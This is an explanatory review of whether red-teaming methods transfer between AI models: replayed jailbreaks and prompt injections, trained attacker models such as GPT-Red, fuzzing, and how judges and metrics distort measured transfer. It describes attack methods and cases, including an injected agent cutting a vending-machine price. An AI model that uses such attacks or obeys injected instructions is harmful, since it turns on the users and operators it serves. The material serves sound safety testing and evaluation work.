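# Do methods for finding AI failures transfer to new models and domains?

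## What can be carried from one model to another

AI models fail in ways that ordinary use seldom reveals. A model may mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to see, or give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Developers, universities and government institutes therefore attack models to find such failures, partly by hand and increasingly with other AI models. But they run each search on a particular model, and developers keep replacing their models. Transfer means that something a tester developed on one model (the source model) works on another (the target model).

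A tester who has spent half a year on one model might have several hundred inputs that made it fail, notes on what tends to work, and a second AI model trained to write attacks. When the developer releases a successor, resending the inputs might take an afternoon, and running the trained attacker against the new model might take a few days. Training a new attacker could take months. The time needed to train a new attacker was the motive for *Climbing the Hill* (2026), in which an attacker trained against one model, GPT-5.6-Terra, succeeded against six others without further training.

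### Models and safety training

A model here is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers train it by showing it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the network learns to turn each input into increasingly abstract internal numbers, called representations; in an image model, the early layers may pick out edges and the later ones faces. Because developers don't write the model's rules by hand, nobody can list in advance the inputs that will make it fail, so testers have to search for them.

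Language models go through two broad stages of training. Pre-training runs the network over billions or trillions of examples and produces a base model with wide knowledge but no particular way of behaving. Post-training adjusts the weights further by giving the model good answers to copy and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that automatic checks score highly. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse some requests and follow its instructions.

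Later training does not usually delete what a model learned in pre-training. If a publisher trains its chatbot to refuse to give away the endings of detective novels, the chatbot will usually still contain the endings that the base model learned from its training text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's vocabulary from the US standards institute NIST, describes attackers who try to recover abilities that developers had used later training to curb.

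People usually use a model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and content filters. An AI agent is also a system, made up of a model, tools such as a browser or an email account, and software that lets it pursue a task over many steps. A failure can come from the model or from the rest of the system, and when a tester moves to a new model, the rest of the system often changes too.

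### Three kinds of failure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The standard case is an image classifier f, which assigns labels to pictures, and a photograph x that it labels correctly. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) defines the attacker's problem as finding the altered picture x′ with the smallest change ‖x′ − x‖ such that f(x′) ≠ f(x). The size of the change can be the number of pixels altered, the Euclidean distance between the pictures, or the largest change to any one pixel. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) shows two pictures of cars that look alike to a human, but the classifier labels one a dog because its representations are close to those of a dog.

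A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a publisher's chatbot that declines to say who the murderer is in a novel may reveal the name when asked for a revision quiz on the final chapter, with answers. Jailbreaks don't have to be imperceptible, and many are long and very odd to read.

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. For example, an agent might be summarising a manager's email when it reads a stranger's message containing a line that asks for every summary to end with a limerick. If limericks start to appear, the injection has worked. This injection is indirect because it sits in material the agent reads, whereas a direct injection is typed by a user to override the developer's rules. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that language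 models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so the model has to work out that the stranger's line is only something to summarise.

### Looking for failures

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. For example, a few colleagues might spend a day trying to make a library's chatbot give the wrong opening hours.

Fuzzing, a method from software testing, automates the repetitive part of finding failures. A program generates many variations of a set of starting inputs, keeps those that reveal something new, and varies them further. To test a chatbot on arithmetic, a fuzzer might start with a simple addition problem, then spell out the digits, add brackets or switch languages, saving any variant that produces a new kind of mistake.

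An automated auditor is an AI agent that probes a model for unwanted behaviour and reports what it finds, without needing to be told exactly which behaviour to look for. For example, it might hold a few hundred conversations with a shopping assistant, find that one brand of tea comes up suspiciously often, follow up with questions about coffee and biscuits, and report the pattern.

Whichever of these is carried over, a judge has to decide whether an output counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes, so how much transfer there appears to be can depend heavily on the judge's criterion. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), attacks re-sent to other generations of Google's Gemma models avoided refusal far more often than they produced anything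 harmful.

### Access to the inside of a model

A tester with white-box access has the model's weights and full design, and can calculate how a small change to any part of the input would affect the output. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs. Developers who publish a model's weights give everyone white-box access, while those who offer only a query interface give others black-box access.

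Many arrangements give an attacker partial access to its target. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. GPT-Red could query its targets only a limited number of times and had no access to their weights, but it often received the probabilities they had assigned to pieces of text, and sometimes a full record of their actions.

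Because attacks can transfer between models, someone who cannot see inside the target can build an attack on a substitute model with open internals and then use it on the target. Researchers first developed this method on image classifiers. Transfer saves testers money, but it also lets attackers practise on an open model without being watched.

### Four things a tester can carry

The simplest thing to carry over is **a single failing input**. Sending it to the target model unchanged is called replay. Replay takes no skill and few queries, and success shows that the same input defeats both models. The inputs can be elaborate. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) replayed forty simulated conversations, which fuzzing had found on one open-weight model, word for word against closed models.

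**A template or perturbation** works on many inputs. For images, Vassilev and colleagues describe universal perturbations, small patterns that an attacker can add to most pictures to cause errors. For text, a template is a frame with a gap, such as the revision quiz, where a tester can insert any novel. Some methods store only a strategy, described in words, and generate the full input later. *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) stores each strategy as a short description, which a separate component turns into a picture with accompanying text.

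Such a strategy may or may not work on other models. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, says it may be "merely a payload overfit to the model that produced it". The study compares two strategies distilled from the failures of one Claude model. The one that relied on apparent corroboration from the agent's surroundings worked better on a Gemini model than the one that exploited how the model handles commanding language. Vassilev and colleagues write that techniques for getting round safeguards are often common to different kinds of models. This could be true even if the exact wording of an attack rarely worked on more than one model.

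**A trained attacker policy** is a model or decision rule that has learned to choose or write attacks. The tester carries over the attacker's weights, which encode what to ask first, how to respond to a refusal, and when to give up on an approach. The attacker then writes new inputs for every target. Wallace and colleagues wanted a "drop-in" red teamer that would work on models that did not exist when they trained it. They set it against many defending models at once, partly because attackers that faced a single defender in early experiments often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks.

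**A search method that starts afresh** on each model carries over only its procedure, not anything the tester found on the source model. The procedure might be a fuzzer's mutation rules, or the rules that Li and colleagues' system uses to grow a tree of strategies from a single seed example. They tested it on twelve models that handle both images and text. High success on all twelve is good evidence that the procedure is general, but hardly any evidence that the models fail on the same inputs.

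These categories overlap. GPT-Red, for example, is a trained policy that also searches, because it can try drafts on the target before it submits one. The less ready-made material a tester brings from another model, the more queries it usually needs to run on the target before anything works.

### When the input fails and the attacker succeeds

The answers can differ even for the same pair of models, as an invented example shows. Two museums run chatbots, A and B, which are both instructed to quote ticket prices only in euros. A tester trains an attacker on A, and it learns to open with a few innocent questions and adapt its message to the replies. Messages that list dollar prices in a table tend to make A answer in dollars, and 60 out of 100 succeed. The tester replays those 60 on B and two of them work, which suggests that almost nothing has transferred.

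The tester then runs the attacker on B. Its opening questions show that tables have no effect on B, but that B tends to copy whatever units the visitor uses. The attacker writes messages full of miles, pounds and dollars, and 50 out of 100 succeed. So the inputs don't transfer, but the attacker that found them does, because its opening questions can find the different weak spots of both chatbots.

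During the development of GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine models, then tried the attacks it had found on each model against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which they took as a sign that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each model.

The 50 successes on B may not all be due to training on A. If an attacker with no training on A had 45 successes with the same number of questions, only the other five would count as carried over from A. A tester would also want to know the retention, which is success after transfer divided by the success of the same method trained directly on B.

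### How far apart the models are

Yuan and colleagues rank three kinds of transfer for adversarial examples by difficulty. The easiest is to a model with the same architecture (the plan of layers and connections) and the same task, but trained on different data or from a different random starting point. Transfer to a different architecture trained for the same task is harder. Transfer to a model trained for a different task is the hardest, and in 2017 they knew of no method that achieved it.

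Language models need a finer scale, because the most common move is to another version or size from the same developer, as with the tester and the newly released successor. The new model may share most of its design with the old one but have had quite different safety training, possibly on the same attacks the tester has on file. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had generated. Old inputs can therefore stop working for a reason that has little to do with how similar the two models' designs are.

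Transfer to another architecture or developer is harder to interpret. Outsiders often do not know the architecture of a closed model, so they have to compare models by developer instead, which mixes differences in architecture with differences in data and safety training.

The other two distances are to another kind of failure and to another kind of system. In the first, an attacker that learned on jailbreaks has to find prompt injections, or an auditor that caught the tea recommendations has to catch flattery. The second can mean going from an image classifier to a language model, or moving the same model from a chat window into an agent. A single input often can't transfer to another kind of system, since an altered photograph is useless against a model that reads only text, but a trained attacker sometimes can. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending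 machine in OpenAI's office and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

Attacks can transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the other direction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) tested attacks from a public competition. The 44 that had broken Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while attacks from GPT-5 succeeded at most 5% of the time on Opus. Transfer is also not guaranteed between models from the same developer. Harmful successes rarely carried over between generations of Gemma, whereas the forty conversations in *ContextualJailbreak* transferred at high rates from an OpenAI model to a group of targets that included a Google model, though much less well to two Claude models. Forty-four attacks is a small set, but if the pattern holds, testers who want inputs they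 can reuse should collect them from the model that is hardest to break.

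## Measuring transfer

The success rates from the prompt-injection competition come from a transfer matrix, a table with a row for each source model and a column for each target model. The entry T(i, j) is the rate at which attacks that testers found on model i succeed on model j. The diagonal entries, T(i, i), give native success, the success rate of attacks on the model they were found on. A row shows how well attacks found on one model work on the others, and a column shows how vulnerable one model is to attacks found on the others.

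An entry T(i, j) of 50% could be impressive or trivial, depending on how hard the target is to break. Retention, T(i, j) / T(j, j), divides the entry by native success on the target. Lift, T(i, j) − B(j), subtracts B(j), the success on the target of a baseline made without using the source model.

In the museum example, the attacker trained on chatbot A succeeded in 50 of 100 attempts on chatbot B, and an untrained attacker succeeded in 45. Suppose an attacker trained directly on B would have succeeded in 55. Retention is 50/55, or 91%, but lift is only five percentage points. The untrained attacker would reach 45/55, or 82%, so most of the 91% reflects how easy B is to break.

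The right baseline depends on what the tester carries over to the new model or domain. A jailbreak prompt should be compared with the same harmful request without the jailbreak, and a trained attacker with an untrained one given the same number of queries. For example, *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares transferred attacker policies with random sampling on the target and reports that the transferred policies do better.

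In *SoK*, a benchmark of jailbreaks, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a different denominator. They divide success on the target by success on the source and call the result the transfer ratio. They built 13 kinds of jailbreak on four source models and tried them on three others. The jailbreak with the highest average ratio, 2.62, succeeded on the targets only 11% of the time, while the one that succeeded on them most often, at 43%, had a ratio of 0.46. The jailbreak with the highest ratio worked only 2.5% of the time on one of its sources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and dividing by such a small number easily produces a large ratio. Xu and colleagues think ratios above 1 probably arise when the target has weaker safeguards than the source.

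### Replay and renewed search

Replay tests whether two models fail on the same inputs. Renewed search, where the tester runs the whole method again on the target, tests whether the method can find any failures there. Because renewed search uses nothing from the source model, its result belongs on the diagonal, where the source and target are the same model.

The two tests can give very different estimates of how vulnerable a model is. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed templates, such as ciphers and role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A tree search, in which an attacker model rewrote its most promising prompts in response to the target's replies, succeeded in 8.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. The templates weren't strictly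 a replay test, because they hadn't been found on a particular source model, but like replayed prompts, they couldn't adapt to the target.

Similar results from renewed search don't mean that models share their weaknesses. Among the prompts that each model actually answered, Franco's tree search broke Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 at rates of 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%. But their weak points barely overlapped. Opus 4.8 gave way on technical requests such as developing exploits, Fable 5 on misinformation, and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation. (Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the other two.)

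### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026) measured both native success and replay in *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, the study of Google's Gemma models mentioned earlier. The study tested four generations of Gemma, released between 2024 and 2026, with 7 billion to 31 billion weights.

Mitra evolved a separate collection of attacks against each model. The search began with 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and varied the strategy (such as role-play or posing as an authority) and the encoding of the text. It sorted the resulting attacks into a grid with 288 slots, one for each combination of strategy, encoding and category of harm, and kept only the highest-scoring attack in each slot. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored the attacks by judging whether each reply was a refusal, whether it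 was harmful and whether it was relevant.

Each search ran for 200 rounds of 50 attacks and produced a filled grid called an archive. Because the search involves chance, Mitra ran it three times on each model with different random seeds, which produced twelve archives. He then replayed every archive on the other three generations.

Native success rates ranged from 12.3% on Gemma 4 to 33.7% on Gemma 3. Replayed attacks succeeded 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, and least often on Gemma 4.

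The first version of the study reported much more transfer, including success rates of about 45% for attacks replayed on Gemma 3. It counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success, even if the reply was harmless. In the corrected version, Mitra found that this overstated native success by a factor of two to three and transfer by a factor of six to sixteen. The error was probably larger for transfer because the search had selected attacks that drew harmful replies from the source model. On another model, the same odd prompt may produce only a confused answer.

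The table shows what the correction did to the move from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4.

| | Counting every non-refusal | Counting harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 archives on Gemma 3 | 68.7% | 33.7% |
| Fresh search on Gemma 4 | 33.9% | 12.3% |
| Gemma 3 archives replayed on Gemma 4 | 14.0% | 2.4% |
| Replay divided by success on Gemma 3 | 20% | 7% |
| Replay divided by fresh search on Gemma 4 (retention) | 41% | 20% |

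The error did not cancel out in the ratios, even though the same judge scored every cell. Retention halved, and the ratio to success in the original setting fell by almost two-thirds.

The corrected ratio of 7% measures how much of the archive's original success remains on the new model. It is also an upper limit on the share of the original successes that still work, because some of the attacks that succeed on Gemma 4 may have failed on Gemma 3. The corrected ratio of 20% compares replay with a new search, so it is the relevant one for a tester deciding whether the old archive can replace a new search. Replay doesn't necessarily find a fifth of the failures that a new search finds, since the two methods may succeed on different requests.

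The ratios differ because Gemma 4 is harder to break in general. Fresh search succeeds 36% as often on Gemma 4 as on Gemma 3, and replay succeeds 20% as often as fresh search on Gemma 4. Multiplying these gives the first ratio, 7%. Even if replay had worked as well as fresh search on Gemma 4, the first ratio would have been only 36%.

Transfer looks even worse when measured by lift. Plain HarmBench requests, with no attack, drew harmful replies from Gemma 4 4.6% of the time, so the lift of the Gemma 3 archives was about minus two points. Replay on Gemma 3 also did worse than plain requests, which succeeded 11.3% of the time. The comparison is rough because the archives give each category of harm the same number of slots and HarmBench does not, but these results give no evidence that the old attacks worked better than plain requests.

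These figures are based on very few successes. An archive holds at most 288 attacks, so 2.4% is at most about seven of them. The standard deviation across the three seeds was 2.1 points for replay and 4.2 points for fresh search on Gemma 4. Moving both figures by one standard deviation in opposite directions gives retention from 2% to 56%, so low transfer is a safer conclusion than any exact ratio. Mitra also withdrew the first version's claim that Gemma 3 was significantly easier to break than Gemma 2. Gemma 3 was easier in every seed, but three seeds are too few to establish significance.

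All four models belong to one family, and they differ in more than their safety training. Each is larger than the last, and only Gemma 3 and 4 can process images. The study therefore can't show why the attacks stopped working, or whether they would transfer better between models from different developers.

The judge is another weak point. Mitra had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, recheck 52 replies. The two judges almost always agreed on whether a reply was a refusal, but the larger one confirmed only 74% of the harmful verdicts. Cohen's kappa for their agreement on harm was 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Correcting the success criterion fixed the largest error, but it made the results depend on the harm verdicts, where the judges agreed least.

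### What can pass for transfer

**Some targets fail without any attack.** In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to three open-weight models. A language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was. By its scores, Llama 2 and Qwen3 never failed, but Vicuna failed on 24% of the requests. A jailbreak that has no effect could therefore seem to transfer to Vicuna about a quarter of the time.

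Some requests used to test jailbreaks aren't harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, which had succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time without a jailbreak. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering that request isn't a failure, so getting a model to answer it doesn't show that a jailbreak works.

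**A lenient judge can count harmless replies as successful attacks.** The simplest judges look for refusal phrases and count a success if they find none. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96.0% according to a keyword judge, but 2.7% according to the language model that scored each answer. They read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

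Judges that are language models can make the same mistake. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes one that reported a successful jailbreak on 61% to 70% of harmless prompts, even though there was no attack. On harmful prompts, the jailbreak success rate it reported was almost exactly one minus the refusal rate. The judge was detecting whether the model had complied with the request, whether or not the request was harmful.

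Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If a is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a),

where TPR is the share of real successes that it catches and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. Suppose a judge catches every real success but also counts 2% of failed attacks. A reported 33.7% would then mean a true rate of 32.3%, which hardly matters. But a reported 2.4% would mean a true rate of 0.4%. False positives therefore do most damage off the diagonal, where real successes are rare, and they make transfer look higher than it is.

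A judge's errors can also differ between targets. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This is because its errors are mostly missed failures on the first model and mostly false alarms on the second. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a type of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Using the same judge for the whole matrix therefore does not make its columns comparable.

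Some judges are more accurate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges' verdicts with human labels on two datasets. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one dataset and 3.9% on the other. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was wrong about roughly a third of the replies it labeled harmful on the second dataset. Even a false positive rate of 3.9% would be too high to measure the 2.4% in the Gemma matrix with any confidence.

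*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic. It compares four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels and finds that their accuracy is close to chance on average. HarmBench's judge agreed with humans on 88% of replies in one of Mu's datasets, but here it agreed on only about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Much of the gap probably arises because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. Still, flagged replies determine the success rate that a tester reports.

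Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Franco counted an attempt as a success when at least four of five judges called it harmful. Individually, the judges called between 20.0% and 66.5% of the same attempts harmful, so with a single judge, the choice of judge could have more than tripled the number of reported successes. But in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and still disagreed with the human labels.

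When successes are rare, a person can read them all. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports manually verified results for five open-weight models and a jailbreak method that appends an optimised string of characters to a request. Attacks built on the target itself succeeded 8.4% of the time, and attacks built on the other four models succeeded 4.5% of the time, a retention of 54%. This is well above the 20% for Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. Retention varied a great deal by target. It was 73% for Mistral and about 20% for Llama-3, but the Llama-3 figure rests on a single success in 100 attacks built on Llama-3 itself.

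**A weak attack can look strong if only the best of many samples is counted.** Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on another. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts.

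Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 on 50 plain requests, without a jailbreak. The model resisted all 50 when they sampled one answer to each. When they sampled 100 answers to each, a language-model judge found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different set of prompts and a more random sampling setting, and reached 83% with 50 samples per request. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of those prompts had reached 88% on the same model.

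The definition of transfer can also make the measured rate depend on the number of attempts. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) studies coding tasks whose requirements push models into writing insecure software. For each case, it counts a transfer if at least one task that worked on the source model also works on the target. Rates between pairs of models were mostly 25% to 45% and reached 61.1%. Under this rule, the target has more chances to fail when the source supplies five working tasks than when it supplies one. A fair baseline would have as many attempts as the transferred attacks.

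**Replaying only successful attacks changes what the matrix measures.** Mitra replayed whole archives, including attacks that had failed on the source model. *ContextualJailbreak* replayed only those that had succeeded. This makes the success rate on the source model 100% by definition, unless the tester reruns the attacks there. In the prompt-injection competition, attacks that had already broken a model did not always break it again. Some of the apparent loss in transfer can therefore come from chance failures that would also occur if the attacks were rerun on the source model.

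Selection can also raise the other entries, because attacks that broke robust models tend to transfer better. It also makes results from different studies hard to compare. For example, the transfer rate from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 is 2.4% when a tester replays the whole archive, but could be as high as 7% if the tester replayed only the attacks that had worked on Gemma 3.

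## Perturbed images and the limits of shared weakness

Researchers first noticed transfer in image classifiers, where it was common. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) cites work from 2014 onwards in which a picture altered to fool one classifier often fooled others too, even if they had different architectures and were trained on different photographs. This is surprising at first, because the attacker tunes the alteration to the weights of a single network and the change is too faint for a person to notice.

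Altered pictures mostly failed to transfer when researchers moved on to models that take both pictures and text, even though the earlier finding had suggested that image models share their weaknesses. A good explanation of transfer has to account for both the early success and the later failure.

### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues start from the premise that training rewards a classifier for correct labels, whichever patterns it uses to reach them. Ears and tails help to pick out dogs, but so might a faint texture that no person would notice.

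They call any such pattern a feature, and define it as a function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as how furry the picture looks. Suppose there are two labels, y = +1 for dogs and y = −1 for cats, and f averages zero over all the pictures. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over pictures. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

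E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with a change that nobody can see. On this account, networks trained on similar photographs learn many of the same non-robust features because those features are in the photographs themselves. A change that reverses a feature for one network therefore also reverses it for the others.

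To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of, say, a dog and picked a wrong label, such as cat. They altered the photograph imperceptibly until a standard classifier labelled it a cat, then gave it that label. They did this to a whole training set, so most of its labels looked wrong to a human. They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

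When the wrong labels were picked at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of the test pictures right on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Guessing would have scored 10%, and a classifier trained on the original set scored 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the new classifier scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for one trained normally.

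In a second version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog as a cat. A classifier that learned the visible shapes from this set would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The classifier trained on this set scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet, which is hard to explain unless the invisible alterations carried information that also holds for real cats. The result also addresses the worry that the alterations in the first version might have added a slight visible resemblance to cats, because here relying on visible shapes would lead to the wrong answer.

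To test the link to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues made a relabelled set with ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and trained five other architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from this set were also, when trained normally, the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Five architectures are too few to rule out some other cause, but Ilyas and colleagues also cite an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, who deliberately built alterations that did not transfer and found that a classifier could not learn much from them. That supports the link between transfer and useful features. It also means, as Ilyas and colleagues accept, that some adversarial examples are quirks of a single model.

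### Features that depend on the training method

These experiments used supervised learning, in which a network learns from labeled pictures, both to produce the altered pictures and to train networks on them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether the fragile features would also be useful to a network trained in another way.

Li and colleagues tried three training methods that don't need labels. In contrastive learning, a network receives two edited copies of a photograph, perhaps cropped or recoloured, and learns to give them similar representations. In masked image modelling it learns to fill in hidden patches, and in diffusion it learns to remove added noise. After using each method, they trained a simple linear classifier on the network's representations to measure how much information about the labels those representations contained.

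Their measure, relative usefulness, is the accuracy reached with one type of feature divided by the accuracy reached with ordinary photographs. They scored each type by its worst result across all four methods. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. Guessing would score a little over 0.1, so the non-robust features were still somewhat useful, but far less than under supervised learning alone, where the original results of Ilyas and colleagues work out to 0.823.

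Li and colleagues then tested transfer directly. Adversarial examples made on one supervised network transferred well to supervised networks with other architectures, but poorly to networks trained by another method, even ones with the same architecture. Yuan and colleagues rank transfers by difficulty and put a change of architecture just above a change of training data. Their ranking leaves out a change of training method, which seems to be a bigger obstacle than architecture.

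Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method and therefore not real features, which goes further than their evidence. Taking the worst result from four methods is a severe test, and a texture could be a real property of cats without helping a network fill in missing patches. But their results do narrow the original explanation, because they show that training two networks on the same photographs is not enough to give them the same fragile features. The networks must also be learning similar tasks.

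Even this limit depends on the source model. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) studied targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label rather than any wrong label. They assigned a wrong target label to each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and altered the photographs to fool a ResNet-50. With the best of three ways of scoring the alterations, DenseNet-121, a related type of network, gave the target label to 77.9% of the altered photographs. A vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, did so for only 3.9%, and CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions, did so for 0.4%.

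Springer and colleagues then built the attack on a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small alterations to images. Success rose to 36.0% on the vision transformer and 26.7% on CLIP. So networks with different architectures and training share some features that an attacker can manipulate, but an attack built on an ordinary network relies mostly on features they don't share. Making the source network more robust beyond a certain point reduced transfer to ordinary networks. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source network ignores many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use.

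Low transfer from one source model is therefore weak evidence that two models share no weakness. High transfer of untargeted attacks is also weaker evidence of a shared weakness than it appears, because an attack counts as a success even if the target model makes a different error from the source model. A targeted attack that transfers is stronger evidence, because two networks with 1,000 possible labels would rarely produce the same wrong one by chance.

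### Attacks on the input and on the representation

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. An image jailbreak is an image altered to make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. In 2024 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues looked for image jailbreaks that would transfer among more than 40 vision-language models, and mostly failed, even when they optimised an image against eight models at once. Javier Rando and colleagues independently found poor transfer in models that process images and text together from the start.

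Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, tried to explain why these pictures failed to transfer when altered pictures had transferred between classifiers, and jailbreak prompts between language models. They distinguish attacks on the input from attacks on the representation. An attack on the input changes something that every model receives in the same form, such as a photograph's pixels or a prompt's words. An attack on the representation changes a model's internal numbers, which each model may arrange differently. They expect attacks on the input to transfer, but attacks on the representation to transfer only if the two models happen to arrange their numbers in the same way.

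The simplest case is a pair of networks that give the same answer to everything. Let the first compute a score

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is the representation of picture x, a list of H numbers, and w is the list of weights that combines them into the score. The second network has the same representation, but rotated: φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is a rotation. Its weights, w̃ = Qᵀw, cancel the rotation exactly:

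w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x).

An attack on the input replaces x with an altered picture x + δ. The two networks give the same scores to any given picture, including x + δ, so the attack harms both equally and transfers perfectly.

An attack on the representation adds δ to the internal numbers instead. This changes the first network's score by w · δ and the second's by w̃ · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). If the attacker can add a change of length ε, the most harmful choice for the first network points along w, so δ = εw/‖w‖. The first score then moves by ε‖w‖ and the second by εw · (Qw)/‖w‖. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the harm that survives:

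R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy Qw.

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose the first network represents a picture as (2, 1) and uses only the first number, so its weights are w = (1, 0) and its score is 2. In the second network, both the representation and the weights are rotated clockwise by about 53 degrees (cosine 0.6, sine 0.8). It represents the same picture as (2, −1), and its weights are (0.6, −0.8). Its score is 0.6 × 2 + (−0.8) × (−1), which is also 2.

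The attacker adds 1 to the first internal number of each network. The first network's score rises from 2 to 3. The second network's representation becomes (3, −1), and its score rises by 0.6, which is cos θ, to 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. With a rotation of 90 degrees, the attack would not have changed the second network's score, and with 180 degrees it would have lowered that score by as much as it raised the first network's.

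If the rotation is random, the average size of R in two dimensions is 2/π, or about 0.64, so a good deal of the attack survives. In many dimensions almost nothing does. Qw then points in a random direction, and a random direction in a large space is nearly at right angles to any given one. For large H the average size of R is close to

√(2 / (πH)).

Some of the language models that Gupta and colleagues tested have representations of 4,096 numbers. For H = 4,096, the formula gives about 0.012, so an attack that moved the first score by 100 points would typically move the second by a little over one point, and would be as likely to lower it as to raise it.

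In Gupta and colleagues' formula, the harm falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions, so four times as many dimensions halve it, although they describe the fall as exponential. The chance of strong transfer does fall exponentially. They show that the probability of |R| being at least t is at most 2exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that even a tenth of the harm survives is below three in a billion.

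The derivation shows that two models can behave identically and still not share an attack on their representations. It can't show that attacks on the input transfer between real models, because it assumes that both networks give the same score to every picture. Two real classifiers may agree on almost every ordinary photograph but disagree about altered ones. Real networks also differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, and two networks that started from the same weights may hardly be rotated relative to each other.

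### Tests on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues began with the easiest kind of transfer. They trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, and each reached about 95% accuracy. They then took 20 pictures from one class and looked for a single change that would make a classifier give all of them a particular wrong label.

Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the source, or slightly less well, but changes to an internal layer rarely worked on any classifier except the source. Changes to the first layer sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the classifiers' representations were still similar there. Larger changes were more effective on the source but did not transfer better, and neither did changes optimised on as many as seven classifiers at once. A different random seed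 was apparently enough to make each network arrange its internal representations differently.
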